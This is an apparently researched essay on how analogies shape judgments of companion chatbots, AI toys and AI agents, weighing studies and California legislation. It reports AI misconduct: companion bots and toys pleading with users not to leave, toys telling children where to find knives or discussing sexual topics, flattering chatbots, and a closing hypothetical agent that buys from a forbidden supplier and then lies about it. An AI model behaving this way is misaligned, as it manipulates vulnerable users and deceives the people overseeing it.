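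According to Hou and colleagues, Inie and colleagues found in 2024 that anthropomorphic descriptions of AI products did not affect people's overall trust in them. For *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe and colleagues (2020) had people read a metaphor for a chat agent before using it. The agent was played by a hidden human operator who did not know which metaphor the user had read. Users rated the agent more highly when the metaphor suggested low competence, but people deciding whether to try an agent preferred a competent one. A comparison that suggests high competence may therefore attract customers and then disappoint them, as Moreau and colleagues warned.

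### Messages about bias and power

Campaigners also test comparisons, usually to find out which ones win support. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises them to explain that AI "echoes" or "amplifies" society's biases. The advice is based partly on three surveys of 7,867 American adults. The institute ran them between July 2022 and March 2023, when chatbots like ChatGPT were new or not yet available. Some participants read a short message and others read nothing.

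Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was only 1.8% higher among people who read a message calling AI an echo of society's biases than among people who read nothing, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 6.5% higher among people who read a version adding that AI "echoes the interests of people in positions of power". Both versions used the echo metaphor, so the added claim about power probably explains the larger effect.

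The messages also stated that AI causes "real harm". Readers who then agree that AI causes harm may be repeating what they have just read. To isolate the metaphor's effect, the institute would have needed another group that read the same claims in literal wording, like the "problem" version in Steen and colleagues' experiments.

A different message had a more striking effect in focus groups and interviews. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. According to the FrameWorks Institute, they seemed reassured when they read that AI finds patterns in data but is not conscious as humans are. However, an AI system could escape its operators' control without being conscious, just as an autopilot can crash a plane, so anyone who felt safer because of the statement about consciousness drew a conclusion it doesn't support.

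The institute also warns that people who see technology as a tool for making life easier find it harder to think critically about its harms. This warning is an interpretation of how people talk about AI. Chen and colleagues' experiment supports it a little, because people trusted the models' output more after watching the tool video than after watching the companion video. However, the experiment didn't require participants to think about harms.

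Other campaigners have varied the risk a message describes rather than the analogy it uses. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about human extinction had the least. The result is not evidence about analogies, but it is another sign that the content of a message matters.

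### Why the companion video worked and the verbs did not

Chen and colleagues changed people's beliefs about AI, while Hou and colleagues mostly did not. One reason may be that the companion video spent part of its five minutes explaining what kind of thing a language model is, while the edited articles contained no new account of AI. A short phrase can prompt a comparison, as "crime is a beast" does, but people have talked about computers "thinking" and "remembering" for decades, and a reader can take these words as shorthand without comparing the computer to a person.

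The experiments also measured different things. Readers who believe that Robin has intentions may still disagree about whether it is dangerous. One mother might expect an app that understands her daughter to look after her, while another might fear that it will manipulate her. If the same description made the first mother less worried and the second more worried, their average worry could stay the same. Hou and colleagues compared averages, so their results don't show whether the wording moved some readers in opposite directions.

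The table shows what each team asked people to judge.

| Experiment | What differed between groups | What people judged | Was it a specific product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khadpe and colleagues | The metaphor for a chat agent | How good it was to use | Yes, one made for the experiment |
| Inie and colleagues | Human-like wording | Trust | Yes, AI products |
| Chen and colleagues | A video about what language models are | Mental capacities, trust and factual answers | Only for the factual answers, with the invented Theta |
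| Hou and colleagues | Human-like wording, or articles about danger | Responsibility, control, jobs, safety testing and effect on society | No |
| FrameWorks Institute | Messages about bias and power, or no message | Harm from biased AI, among other things | No |

Hou and colleagues came closest to measuring perceived risk, and the FrameWorks Institute measured beliefs about one kind of harm. Chen and colleagues did not ask about harm. None of these researchers asked people how likely a particular product was to hurt its users, and none compared the effect of likening a product to a friend with that of likening it to a medicine. Their results therefore can't show how much a parent's view of Robin would change if someone likened it to a sedative.

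A direct test would give three groups the same description of Robin, then tell one that it is like a close friend, tell another that it is like a sedative, and give the third no comparison. The researchers could ask how likely Robin is to harm a 16-year-old within a year and who should pay if it does. The test would probably have to be large, because in the crime experiments, Steen and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 967 people for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect.

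Participants should write down what could go wrong, in their own words, before they see any rating scales. Someone who compares the product to a friend might write "bad advice" and someone who compares it to a sedative might write "can't stop using it", yet both might rate the risk at 4 out of 7. An experiment that recorded only the ratings would find that the analogy had no effect, even though these two people would watch for different harms.

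## Tool, companion, therapist or medicine: judging companion chatbots

Robin is invented, but researchers have studied people who use real chatbots, so we can check some of the predictions that follow from each analogy.

### A tool that people mistake for a person

Someone who sees a chatbot as a tool will mainly expect errors and misuse, and the usual remedy is to teach people how to use it. ITIF, the think tank that opposes applying social media rules to chatbots, wants children to learn how unhealthy relationships with technology develop and that AI systems have no emotions. Parental controls would protect them until they can judge this for themselves. ITIF has little faith in warning labels because most users ignore them.

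Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, also want people to treat chatbots mainly as tools. They accept that some users have felt less lonely for a while, but point to reports of emotional dependence, worsening symptoms and self-harm. They think fluent and apparently caring replies mislead people into treating the software as a social being.

However, their explanation of the harm depends on chatbots adapting to please users, which ordinary tools such as hammers do not do. Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding replies that people find warm and empathic. This moves the model towards what users like, and users come to depend on what it reinforces. A chatbot may agree with a user's false belief, and Maurich Novelli and colleagues think this can happen even to people who mostly use chatbots for practical tasks.

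If they are right about this loop, telling users that a chatbot is only a tool addresses only half of it. Developers would also have to stop rewarding agreement and warmth so heavily. Calling the chatbot a tool could even have a drawback, since people in Chen and colleagues' experiment trusted language models' output more after the tool video than after the companion video.

### A companion that belongs to a company

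People who think of a chatbot as a companion worry about relationship problems, especially dependence and manipulation. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) studied people who might be at risk of both. The researchers surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 users of Replika, which its maker markets as a companion, and interviewed 30 people. Everyone surveyed had used one of the two for more than three hours a week for at least a month.

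The users liked some human qualities in their chatbots, such as emotional warmth and personal replies, as well as qualities that no human has, such as round-the-clock availability and never losing patience. Some had formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot was a real person. The two products' uses overlapped, as some people wrote with Replika's help and others confided in ChatGPT. Manoli and colleagues cite earlier studies in which about a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion, and about a tenth of Replika users used it for practical purposes.

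These were heavy users who had volunteered, so the study can't show how common such attachments are. But their reasons point to the main difference between a chatbot and a friend. A teenager may like Robin because it never tires of her, whereas friends are sometimes busy and lose patience. Bernstein argues that adolescents need this friction, because disagreement and embarrassment among friends teach them how to get along with people.

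Bernstein also quotes a message that a companion bot may send when a user tries to leave: "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" If a boyfriend said this, it would be emotional blackmail. The bot doesn't need the user, but its maker may earn more if the user stays.

Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, take the relationship itself as the thing to regulate. They compared Australia's online safety code, the New York and California laws of 2025, and OpenAI's own safety rules, and found three kinds of measure:

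- **"Locks and blocks"** keep children out or filter harmful content.
- **Relational measures** deal with unhealthy patterns between user and chatbot, such as growing dependence.
- **Accountability measures** make companies assess their risks and answer for them.

Australia's code was strong on access, content and accountability but did less about relationships. OpenAI's rules did the most about relationships but offered little accountability. Fraser and colleagues want all of these protections, plus a general duty of care, because a list of banned outputs does not address the power a company has when it controls millions of people's intimate conversations. They also warn against treating users as ill or socially deficient. Most users know that they are talking to a machine, and many use the chatbot alongside human relationships rather than in place of them.

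ITIF objects that broad duties of this kind are vague, and that companies afraid of lawsuits would block useful conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. Likening Robin to a friend also gives no reason to impose a duty of care on its maker, because the law mostly leaves friends alone, however badly they treat each other. That duty is more familiar in relationships where one side has far more power or knowledge, such as between a therapist and a patient.

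### A therapist without a licence

The therapist analogy draws attention to bad advice, missed signs of danger and false credentials. ITIF cites a Stanford study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental health advice. Using OpenAI's figures, Fraser and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT has more than a million conversations about suicide every week. This shows how often a poor reply could matter, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal.

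States have responded with rules much like those for human therapists. According to ITIF, Illinois and Nevada regulate the use of AI in licensed mental health services. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a companion platform, over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed professional. Utah requires that licensed therapists help develop mental health chatbots, and calls for tests to ensure that a chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. ITIF supports Utah's approach and argues that the standard for a chatbot should be no higher than for a person.

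A fault in one model can reach every user on the same day, while one therapist's bad habit affects a few dozen patients, so the comparison with licensed therapists is less fair than it sounds. On the other hand, many American teenagers cannot get an appointment with a therapist, and ITIF points to the shortage of professionals, especially in rural areas. A chatbot that is worse than a therapist could still be better or worse than no help at all, and we can't learn which by comparing it with a therapist.

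The main difference is how the relationship begins. A patient goes to a therapist for treatment, and the therapist owes her certain duties. A teenager might open Robin to complain about her homework and mention an hour later that she has stopped eating. She didn't come as a patient, and Robin's maker never offered to treat her. Licensing can stop a chatbot from posing as a therapist, but it does little for people who confide in one that makes no such claim.

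### A medicine that nobody has tested

Under Bernstein's version of the medicine analogy, health regulators would look at a chatbot's effect on health instead of its maker's intentions, so selling Robin for companionship would no longer keep it outside the rules. Bernstein describes three layers of harm: missing safeguards against things like self-harm, designs that make users dependent, and damage to social skills. Most existing laws deal only with the missing safeguards.

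Bernstein wants regulators to have the power to recall chatbots, but they would seldom have to use it. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, because companies know an agency could act if they didn't. Some carmakers already fix faults by sending a software update, and a chatbot's maker could switch off a harmful feature in the same way. A rule for the whole industry would also help companies that want safer products, because a company that makes its chatbot less engaging may now lose users to its rivals.

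Bernstein then argues that laws keeping minors away from companion chatbots are really recalls, because companies can redesign their products and bring them back. An earlier article, Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), had used the medicine analogy to support a ban on minors' access. Calling such a measure a recall makes it sound less final, but whether it is depends on the law. The proposed federal GUARD Act, one of Bernstein's examples, would keep minors away from any chatbot that simulates companionship. A recalled car is still a car when it returns to the road, but Robin could return to minors only if it stopped being a companion, so for its maker the Act would be a ban. A law modelled on recalls would have to set a test that a companion could pass.

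The medicine analogy also lacks a counterpart for the illness. Regulators approve some drugs with severe side effects because the disease is worse. Bernstein's pre-launch test covers the three layers of harm but no benefits to weigh against them. Suppose Robin comforts 1,000 isolated teenagers and leads 50 others to see less of their friends. A drug regulator would want to know how much each group gained or lost, but somebody would first have to define Robin's purpose.

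Medical approval is also slow. Brookings puts the time from development to approval at about nine years for a drug and seven for a medical device. A chatbot approved on that timetable would be long out of date. Bernstein proposes continued monitoring after release, because both the software and the company's reasons for its design choices can change.

### Social media again

Senator Steve Padilla, who co-wrote California's 2026 chatbot law, presented it as a way to "prevent another repeat of the social media disaster" (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, *A Victory for Children*). This comparison suggests age limits and rules against habit-forming design, and California has applied both to social media itself. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the chatbot law on the same day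 as a law on social media companies. Those companies must now either drop features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or keep those users off their platforms.

ITIF thinks the analogy has misled legislators. It argues that "addiction" is not an accurate medical term for chatbot use, and that government time limits take decisions away from parents. It also objects to comparing chatbots to cigarettes or alcohol, because every cigarette contains the same dangerous compounds, whereas chatbots differ a great deal.

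That last difference is a good reason not to treat all chatbots alike, but it is also a reason to test each one, as we would if we treated them like medicines. ITIF's appeal to the research is weaker, because ITIF also describes the effects of chatbots as under-researched and asks Congress to fund more studies. If few researchers have looked for a harm, their failure to find it is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

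ITIF also uses analogies, comparing children's attachment to chatbots with their fondness for Elmo from *Sesame Street*, and reminders to take a break with a streaming service's message asking whether anyone is still watching. Unlike Elmo, though, a chatbot can ask a particular child why she stayed away yesterday. ITIF itself objects to companions that act sad when a user fails to log in.

The dispute over flattery shows how two analogies can lead people to opposite conclusions from the same fact. ITIF cites a study in *Science* in which people preferred flattering AI models even when the models gave bad advice. ITIF concludes that removing flattery would take away much of what people want from the models. Someone who compares chatbots to medicines would be alarmed that users prefer the version that is worse for them.

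Robin differs from social media mainly in that its users don't interact with each other. A teenager who leaves a social network may lose touch with all the friends who stay on it, which makes it hard for one family to act alone. If she gives up Robin, she loses only the chatbot, so her family can act more easily without others. This supports ITIF's emphasis on parental controls, provided that her parents know she uses Robin.

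### Two trials with real chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial with 981 people, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned the topic. Some people discussed a personal subject each day, such as what they were grateful for, some discussed an impersonal one, such as how history shaped technology, and the rest chose freely.

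At the end, the researchers measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, and emotional dependence and problematic use on scales from 1 to 5. Problematic use means excessive or compulsive use that harms other parts of a person's life. The table shows the estimated differences between groups after adjusting for starting scores and daily chatting time.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
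|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

These differences are small, and those for voice are hard to interpret because they are adjusted for time spent chatting. The table compares voice and text users who chatted for equally long, so it leaves out any effect the voices had by making people chat longer. On average, people who used text chatted for 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging one. When Fang and colleagues allowed the effect of voice to vary with time spent chatting, its advantages faded among heavier users.

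The most worrying result was that people who chatted for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use, even after adjustment for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum. Longer chats may have made people lonelier, or people who became lonelier for other reasons during the four weeks may have chatted more. Bernstein cites a paper from the same research project for the claim that heavy, long-term use "increases loneliness", but this trial can't establish that.

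The trial also can't show whether ChatGPT helped, because every participant used it. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships. With so few people, though, the trial could easily have missed a small effect.

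Guingrich and Graziano found that people in the Replika group who most wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more human, and that those who saw it as more human reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. That effect could be good or bad. The measure counted only how far an answer lay from neutral, so a user who found Replika very helpful scored the same as one who found it very harmful. The researchers did not randomly assign how human the chatbot seemed, so some other trait could explain both answers.

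### Which predictions held up

The evidence most clearly supports a prediction from the social media analogy, that design can increase use. Participants randomly assigned to the engaging voice chatted about 42% longer than those assigned to text. That was less than two extra minutes a day, but the researchers had asked for only five minutes and weren't trying to keep anyone online.

The companion and medicine analogies both lead us to expect dependence, and the evidence partly supports this. Average dependence was low, at 1.45 out of 5 after one week. It was higher among people who chatted for longer, which fits the idea of a dose, but testing whether longer use causes dependence would require assigning chat time at random.

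Neither trial showed whether the friend analogy or the sedative analogy better predicts how chatbots affect loneliness. Three weeks of Replika had no detectable effect, but six months might, because a teenager can call her friends less for three weeks without losing them.

The results give reason to doubt that sticking to practical matters makes a chatbot as safe as any other tool. Among people who talked about impersonal topics, dependence rose more steeply with daily use than among those who chose their own topics. This fits Maurich Novelli and colleagues' warning about practical users. However, extra time was linked to a smaller loss of socialising in the impersonal group than in the other group.

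The therapist analogy is almost untested here. Talking about personal subjects slightly increased loneliness and slightly reduced dependence, but a daily prompt about gratitude is very different from therapy, and the main measures did not cover how well a chatbot handles a crisis.

Trials of this size also provide little evidence about rare disasters, which caused much of the public alarm. Even if none of 981 people came to serious harm, the true rate over four weeks could be as high as about 300 per 100,000, using the upper 95% confidence limit. The regulator in the earlier example wanted to act at 10 per 100,000 a year. The average participant was about 40 in Fang and colleagues' trial and 34 in Guingrich and Graziano's, so applying either result to 16-year-olds requires another analogy, between adults and adolescents.

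So far, this evidence supports limits on heavy use, and on features that prolong it, more than it supports the claim that companion chatbots harm the average user. The case for keeping minors away from them altogether would have to rest on the rare cases of harm, or on the view that teenagers should not use them while the risks are still unclear.

### How California defines the product

A law can identify the products it regulates by their label, meaning what companies call them and sell them as, or by their function, meaning what they can do for their users.

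The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) goes by function. A "companion chatbot" is an AI system that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by being able to sustain a relationship across several interactions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls this slightly broader than New York's definition, because it doesn't mention remembering users or sending unprompted messages. The law leaves out three kinds of product:

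- bots that are used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help
- video game characters that can talk only about the game, and not about topics such as mental health
- stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

Selling Robin as a homework planner might take it outside New York's definition. It would help much less in California if the planner also asked about Friday's quarrel, because of the word "only" in the first exception.

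Even people who work on these laws can be tempted to define companion chatbots by their labels. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the state's next chatbot bill, describes them as systems "marketed specifically" for emotional support and friendship. That description would exclude ChatGPT, the product that prompted the law. The bill became Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. A definition by label might also cover a museum guide whose maker called it "your art companion".

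Defining the product by function can cover too many products. In *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that SB 243 might cover ordinary website chatbots and virtual assistants. Another firm, Bass, Berry & Sims, expects more chatbots to meet the definition as their abilities grow. ITIF prefers to separate products designed as companions from general-purpose chatbots, so that rules about emotional attachment don't burden a shop's help desk chatbot. But Manoli and colleagues found people confiding in a general-purpose chatbot, and a rule based on the designer's purpose would not cover that use.

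California's definition can also exclude a dangerous product. A chatbot that forgets everything when the user closes the window may be unable to sustain a relationship, but it could still encourage self-harm in a single conversation. Another California bill, *AB 1064* (2025), addressed the danger more directly and would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harm such as encouraging suicide. Newsom vetoed it. Makers would have struggled to prove that a language model could never produce such a reply, so the bill might have effectively banned companion chatbots for children.

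Adam's Law (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026) keeps SB 243's definition but replaces its short list of duties towards minors with a much longer one. The new duties, most of which begin in July 2027, do not follow a single analogy.

| What companies must do for users under 18 | Where a similar rule is familiar |
|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks before releasing a chatbot or a major update | Medicine |
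| Try to prevent it from diagnosing or treating them, unless it is a regulated medical device | Therapist |
| Try to prevent it from simulating romance, claiming a special bond or discouraging breaks | Companion |
| Turn off notifications, and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings | Social media |
| Provide parental controls and regular reminders that the user is talking to AI | Tool |

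Legislators could therefore take a remedy from each comparison and apply it to the harm it suits, without deciding what a chatbot most resembles. The law passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and OpenAI supported it.

The borrowed rules are sometimes weaker than the originals. A drug maker needs FDA approval before selling its product, while a chatbot's maker writes its own risk assessment and then releases the product. For chatbots already on the market, the first independent audits aren't due until January 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, so if Robin's maker is a small company, it could operate for years before needing an independent audit.

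Robin's Monday message would no longer arrive as a notification unless a parent allowed it. Robin could still keep the quarrel in its memory if its maker added safeguards, because the rules on memory are looser for users aged 16 and over. A ten-year-old could also use a companion chatbot, within the time limits. But if the same chatbot came inside a teddy bear, a different California law would apply, which Newsom signed on the same day. That law places a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children under 16.

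## Toy or talking partner: judging AI toys

If Robin's maker put the same software in a teddy bear, people would judge it differently even if every conversation were the same. Parents, shops and regulators have long judged stuffed toys, mostly by their eyes, seams and stuffing.

### Two ways to test a bear

American toy safety rules mostly cover injuries caused by a toy's materials and parts. Testers check whether small pieces come off, whether the paint contains lead and whether the toy catches fire too easily. Many limits depend on the child's age. For example, a toy for children under three may not contain a part that fits inside a cylinder about as wide as a toddler's throat.

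Someone who thinks of the bear as a talking partner, perhaps as a babysitter left alone with the child, will check other things.

| | Judged as a toy | Judged as a talking partner |
|---|---|---|
| What testers examine | Eyes, seams, paint, fabric, battery cover | Answers, memory, microphone, reaction to a goodbye |
| A clear failure | An eye that comes off and fits in the cylinder | Telling a child where the knives are |
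| Why age matters | Toddlers put things in their mouths | Young children may believe and obey what they hear |
| What one tested bear reveals about the others | A good deal, because the factory uses the same materials | Less, because replies vary with the child, the day and the latest update |

An AI toy can pass a safety test for toys and fail one for talking partners on the same hazard. The battery cover may be screwed shut, as a toy tester would want, while the chatbot tells the child where to look for loose batteries.

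### What the toys told the testers

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, has published reports on dangerous toys for 40 years. Its *Trouble in Toyland* (2025) still covered choking and lead, but the group also tested four toys containing chatbots. Data Privacy and Security Insider lists them as Curio's Grok rocket, FoloToy's Kumma bear and two robots, Miko 3 and Robot MINI, all aimed at children between 3 and 12.

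Kumma had the weakest safeguards. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, it reliably told researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. When a researcher asked how to light a match, Kumma explained the steps and added that matches are for grown-ups. It also answered questions about sexual practices, brought up new ones and asked questions that kept the conversation going. FlowingData (2025) quotes the report's finding that two of the four toys sometimes discouraged testers from leaving.

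FoloToy suspended sales of its AI toys for a time. It also changed its bear, Kumma, after an internal safety audit, The National (2025) reported. PIRG tested seven toys for its November 2026 report, and this time Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

Two other toys did badly. The GoLabs AI Panda gave a ten-point list of places to find knives. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, sold for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row, though Alilo had promised a "rigorous" review after the earlier tests. It also suggested where to find batteries and bleach. The filters in both toys became less reliable as conversations went on, so a tester who asked only one question might have passed both toys.

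Adults asked these questions, and few young children would use the same words. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reported that PIRG accepted this point about "kink", one of the terms it tried, but replied that children may hear such words from older siblings or at school. Toy testers also pull and twist a bear's eyes themselves rather than wait for a child to do it, so PIRG's method is a fair way to find out what a toy can do. But it can't be used to estimate a base rate, because it doesn't show how often children hear such answers.

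Some failures involved privacy rather than conversation. The Curio rocket and the Ropet Kamomo, a robotic pet, listened to people nearby whenever they were on. The Ropet also unexpectedly took photos of a researcher, even in the mode that its maker claims prevents this. A parent could inspect these toys for physical defects without noticing either problem.

### Alive, a friend or a thing

The danger of a bad answer depends partly on what the child thinks is giving it. Children Now (2026), the advocacy group that sponsored California's ban, told legislators that young children often believe conversational AI has human-like knowledge, intentions and authority, so they may follow its advice when it is wrong. The group also argued that children treat voice assistants as agents and may rely on them for guidance and emotional contact.

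The research it cited for these claims is thin and fairly old. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the first claim rests on a 2017 paper by Druga and colleagues, with "initial explorations" in its subtitle, and the second on a 2019 paper by Lovato and Piper. Both came out before ChatGPT, when a voice assistant could set a timer or look up a fact but couldn't hold a long conversation about a quarrel at nursery. Today's toys give children more reason to see them as friends, so the effect could now be stronger. But children who have grown up around chatbots might be quicker to recognise one. We can't tell which from studies of older devices.

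Speaking kindly to a chatbot bear is weak evidence that a child thinks it is alive, since a child may pour tea for an ordinary teddy bear and wish it goodnight while knowing it is stuffed. Researchers would learn more by asking the child whether the bear gets hungry, whether it minds being left in a cupboard, and whether the child would do what it says if a parent had said the opposite. The last question matters most for safety, because a child could class the bear as a thing and still obey it, as people follow a satnav down the wrong road.

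Knowing that something is a machine may not prevent attachment to it, as some of the adults in Manoli and colleagues' study showed. So teaching a child to say "it's only a toy" might do little to prevent dependence, though it could make the child less trusting.

Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) offers the rule of thumb that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy". With an ordinary bear, the child invents both sides of the conversation and decides what the bear wants. A chatbot takes over one side and can bring up subjects the child never thought of, as Kumma did. This difference from other toys seems more important than whether the child thinks the bear is alive.

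Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, tested Miko 3 and two other AI toys and gave AI toys an overall risk rating of "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (January 2026). It advised parents to buy none for children aged 5 and under, and to be extremely cautious for those aged 6 to 12.

Toy rules are also strictest for the youngest children, so both analogies support strict limits at that age, but they lead to different judgments as children grow. A ten-year-old is unlikely to swallow a toy bear's eye, but romantic or sexual conversations with a chatbot may become a bigger risk in adolescence. A legislator who wants to set an age limit therefore has to decide which kind of danger the limit should address.

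### How California defined a toy

California's SB 867 bans the manufacture and sale of toys that contain a companion chatbot, as the state's 2025 chatbot law defines the term. Legislators changed the age limit twice across the versions reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026).

| Version | What counted as a toy | Age of the children |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | A product "designed or intended by the manufacturer" for play | 12 or younger |
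| 23 February | The same | Under 18 |
| 13 August | A *physical* product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play | Under 18 |
| 27 August | The same | Under 16 |

The legislature passed the final version on 31 August, with one vote against it in the Assembly and none in the Senate. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September. The ban starts on 1 January 2027 and ends on 1 January 2031.

The first limit suits the toy analogy, since US law already requires independent testing of products made mainly for children of 12 or younger. But Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, argued for it partly by citing the case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after a long relationship with a chatbot. Padilla then said companies were now putting "this same technology" into toys. This analogy from an app to a toy is a better reason to worry about teenagers than about toddlers.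 A limit of 16 includes toys aimed at children of Sewell's age, which a limit of 12 would have left out.

The argument has some basis, because an app and a bear can use the same kind of language model. But Sewell exchanged private messages with a romantic character for months, whereas a four-year-old talks to a bear aloud, often where a parent can hear. A four-year-old may also be less able than Sewell was to doubt what the bear says. These differences make the argument a poor guide to how often toys will cause harm like his, though they don't refute it.

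The August change of wording, which added "marketed", may matter as much as the age. Under the earlier versions, a company could have argued that it never intended its bear for children. More than 155 child safety groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay in November 2026, and according to Daily Voice, they had found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Many of the listings promoted toys for children as young as three while giving an age range of 16 to 18. The new wording makes it harder for a seller to rely on a stated age range that its own advertising contradicts.

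The definition also fits the talking-partner analogy better than it fits the test results that helped the law pass. The ban might not cover a toy without memory that explained how to light a match, just as the chatbot law might not cover an app without memory. Yet a warm, attentive toy bear that refused every dangerous request would be illegal.

The ban starts in January, so shops can still sell these toys for Christmas 2026. The groups asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales until independent tests show that the toys are safe. Both companies answered that they follow applicable laws, but neither promised to suspend sales. In December, consumer advocates urged more states to ban the toys, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026). Two New York bills on chatbots in toys were awaiting floor votes when the Canadian Toy Association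 (2026) published an update on them. Representative Blake Moore has introduced a federal bill.

### Could toy law deal with talking toys?

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) uses the toy analogy to reach the opposite conclusion from Padilla's. The foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues that California's toy laws identify particular hazards, set standards and hold manufacturers to them, rather than prohibiting whole categories of product, and that the state could do the same for chatbots. It also objects that the bill would ban a toy bear with filters and parental controls as well as one with neither, leaving companies no reason to compete on safety.

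PIRG's results support this objection. Kumma and the Alilo bunny both failed at first, and by November 2026 only one had improved a great deal, but California will treat them alike from January.

Business groups had other complaints. The Civil Justice Association of California thought the definition of a toy could cover products not sold mainly as toys. The California Retailers Association wanted shops to be liable only if they *knowingly* sold a banned toy. The final law has no such condition, so a shop may be liable even if it never examined the toy's software.

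Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk* also appeals to toy law. Padilla wants to apply "those same standards" to the technology inside toys, and sees the moratorium as time to do so. Both sides use toy law as their model, but they disagree about whether companies should be allowed to sell the toys in the meantime.

Neither side addresses how hard it is to define hazards in a conversation that a laboratory can test for. A bear's eye either fits in the test cylinder or it doesn't, and repeating the test gives the same result. A similar check was possible for Hello Barbie, a talking doll that Mattel released in 2015, because someone could have read all of the thousands of prewritten lines it chose from before it went on sale. Nobody can read everything that a language model might say. Even for Hello Barbie, an approved script was not enough, since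 the doll left the market over privacy concerns.

Testers can estimate how often an AI toy gives dangerous answers. Suppose they hold 3,000 realistic conversations with a bear and none contains a dangerous answer. At the upper 95% confidence limit, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 1,000 conversations. If 50,000 children each had one conversation a day, up to about 50 of those conversations could include a dangerous answer. A regulator would have to decide what rate is acceptable and require new tests after each major update. This is more work than measuring a toy's eye, but it is possible and would distinguish the improved Kumma from the bunny.

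Rules for AI toys should also cover the supply chain. Three of the four toys in PIRG's 2025 tests relied on some version of ChatGPT, although OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its models. A toy maker that bought paint labelled as unsuitable for children would have little excuse for using it on a rattle. The toy analogy works well here, and it supports requiring toy companies to show that each component is suitable for the age on the box.

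The Reason Foundation's approach is weakest on attachment. Testers can say goodbye to a talking bear a thousand times and count how often it pleads with them to stay. But it would take at least a year to find out whether living with a bear for that long leaves a child with fewer friends. Until someone does that study, a regulator can't set a limit, and a bear that passes every conversation test could still be bad for the child.

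This is the best argument for a pause, but the law bans the toys until 2031 without instructing any agency to write a standard or pay for a study. The Reason Foundation warned that lawmakers might be no closer to a workable system when the ban ends, and nothing in the law prevents that. Children Now supports the moratorium because children should not be "experimental subjects" for new products. But if the toys stay on sale in other states, much of the evidence about attachment will probably come from children there.

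## Tool, employee or person: judging what AI agents do

An *AI agent* is a system that carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction. A chatbot inside a toy bear can tell a child where to find matches, but an agent could order them. When an agent does something nobody wanted, people have to decide what kind of event it was before they can respond, and they often use an analogy to do so.

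Suppose a bakery owner tells an agent to reorder flour but never to buy from a particular mill. The agent buys from that mill and then reports that it used another.

| | The agent is like a tool | The agent is like an employee |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The product has a defect | A worker disobeyed and then lied |
| What people ask | Did the maker test for this? Do other customers have the same problem? | Who was supervising? Why could it use the company card? Are its other reports true? |
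| Who looks bad | The maker | The agent, and whoever gave it the card |
| Remedy that seems natural | An update for every customer | Less access and closer checks |

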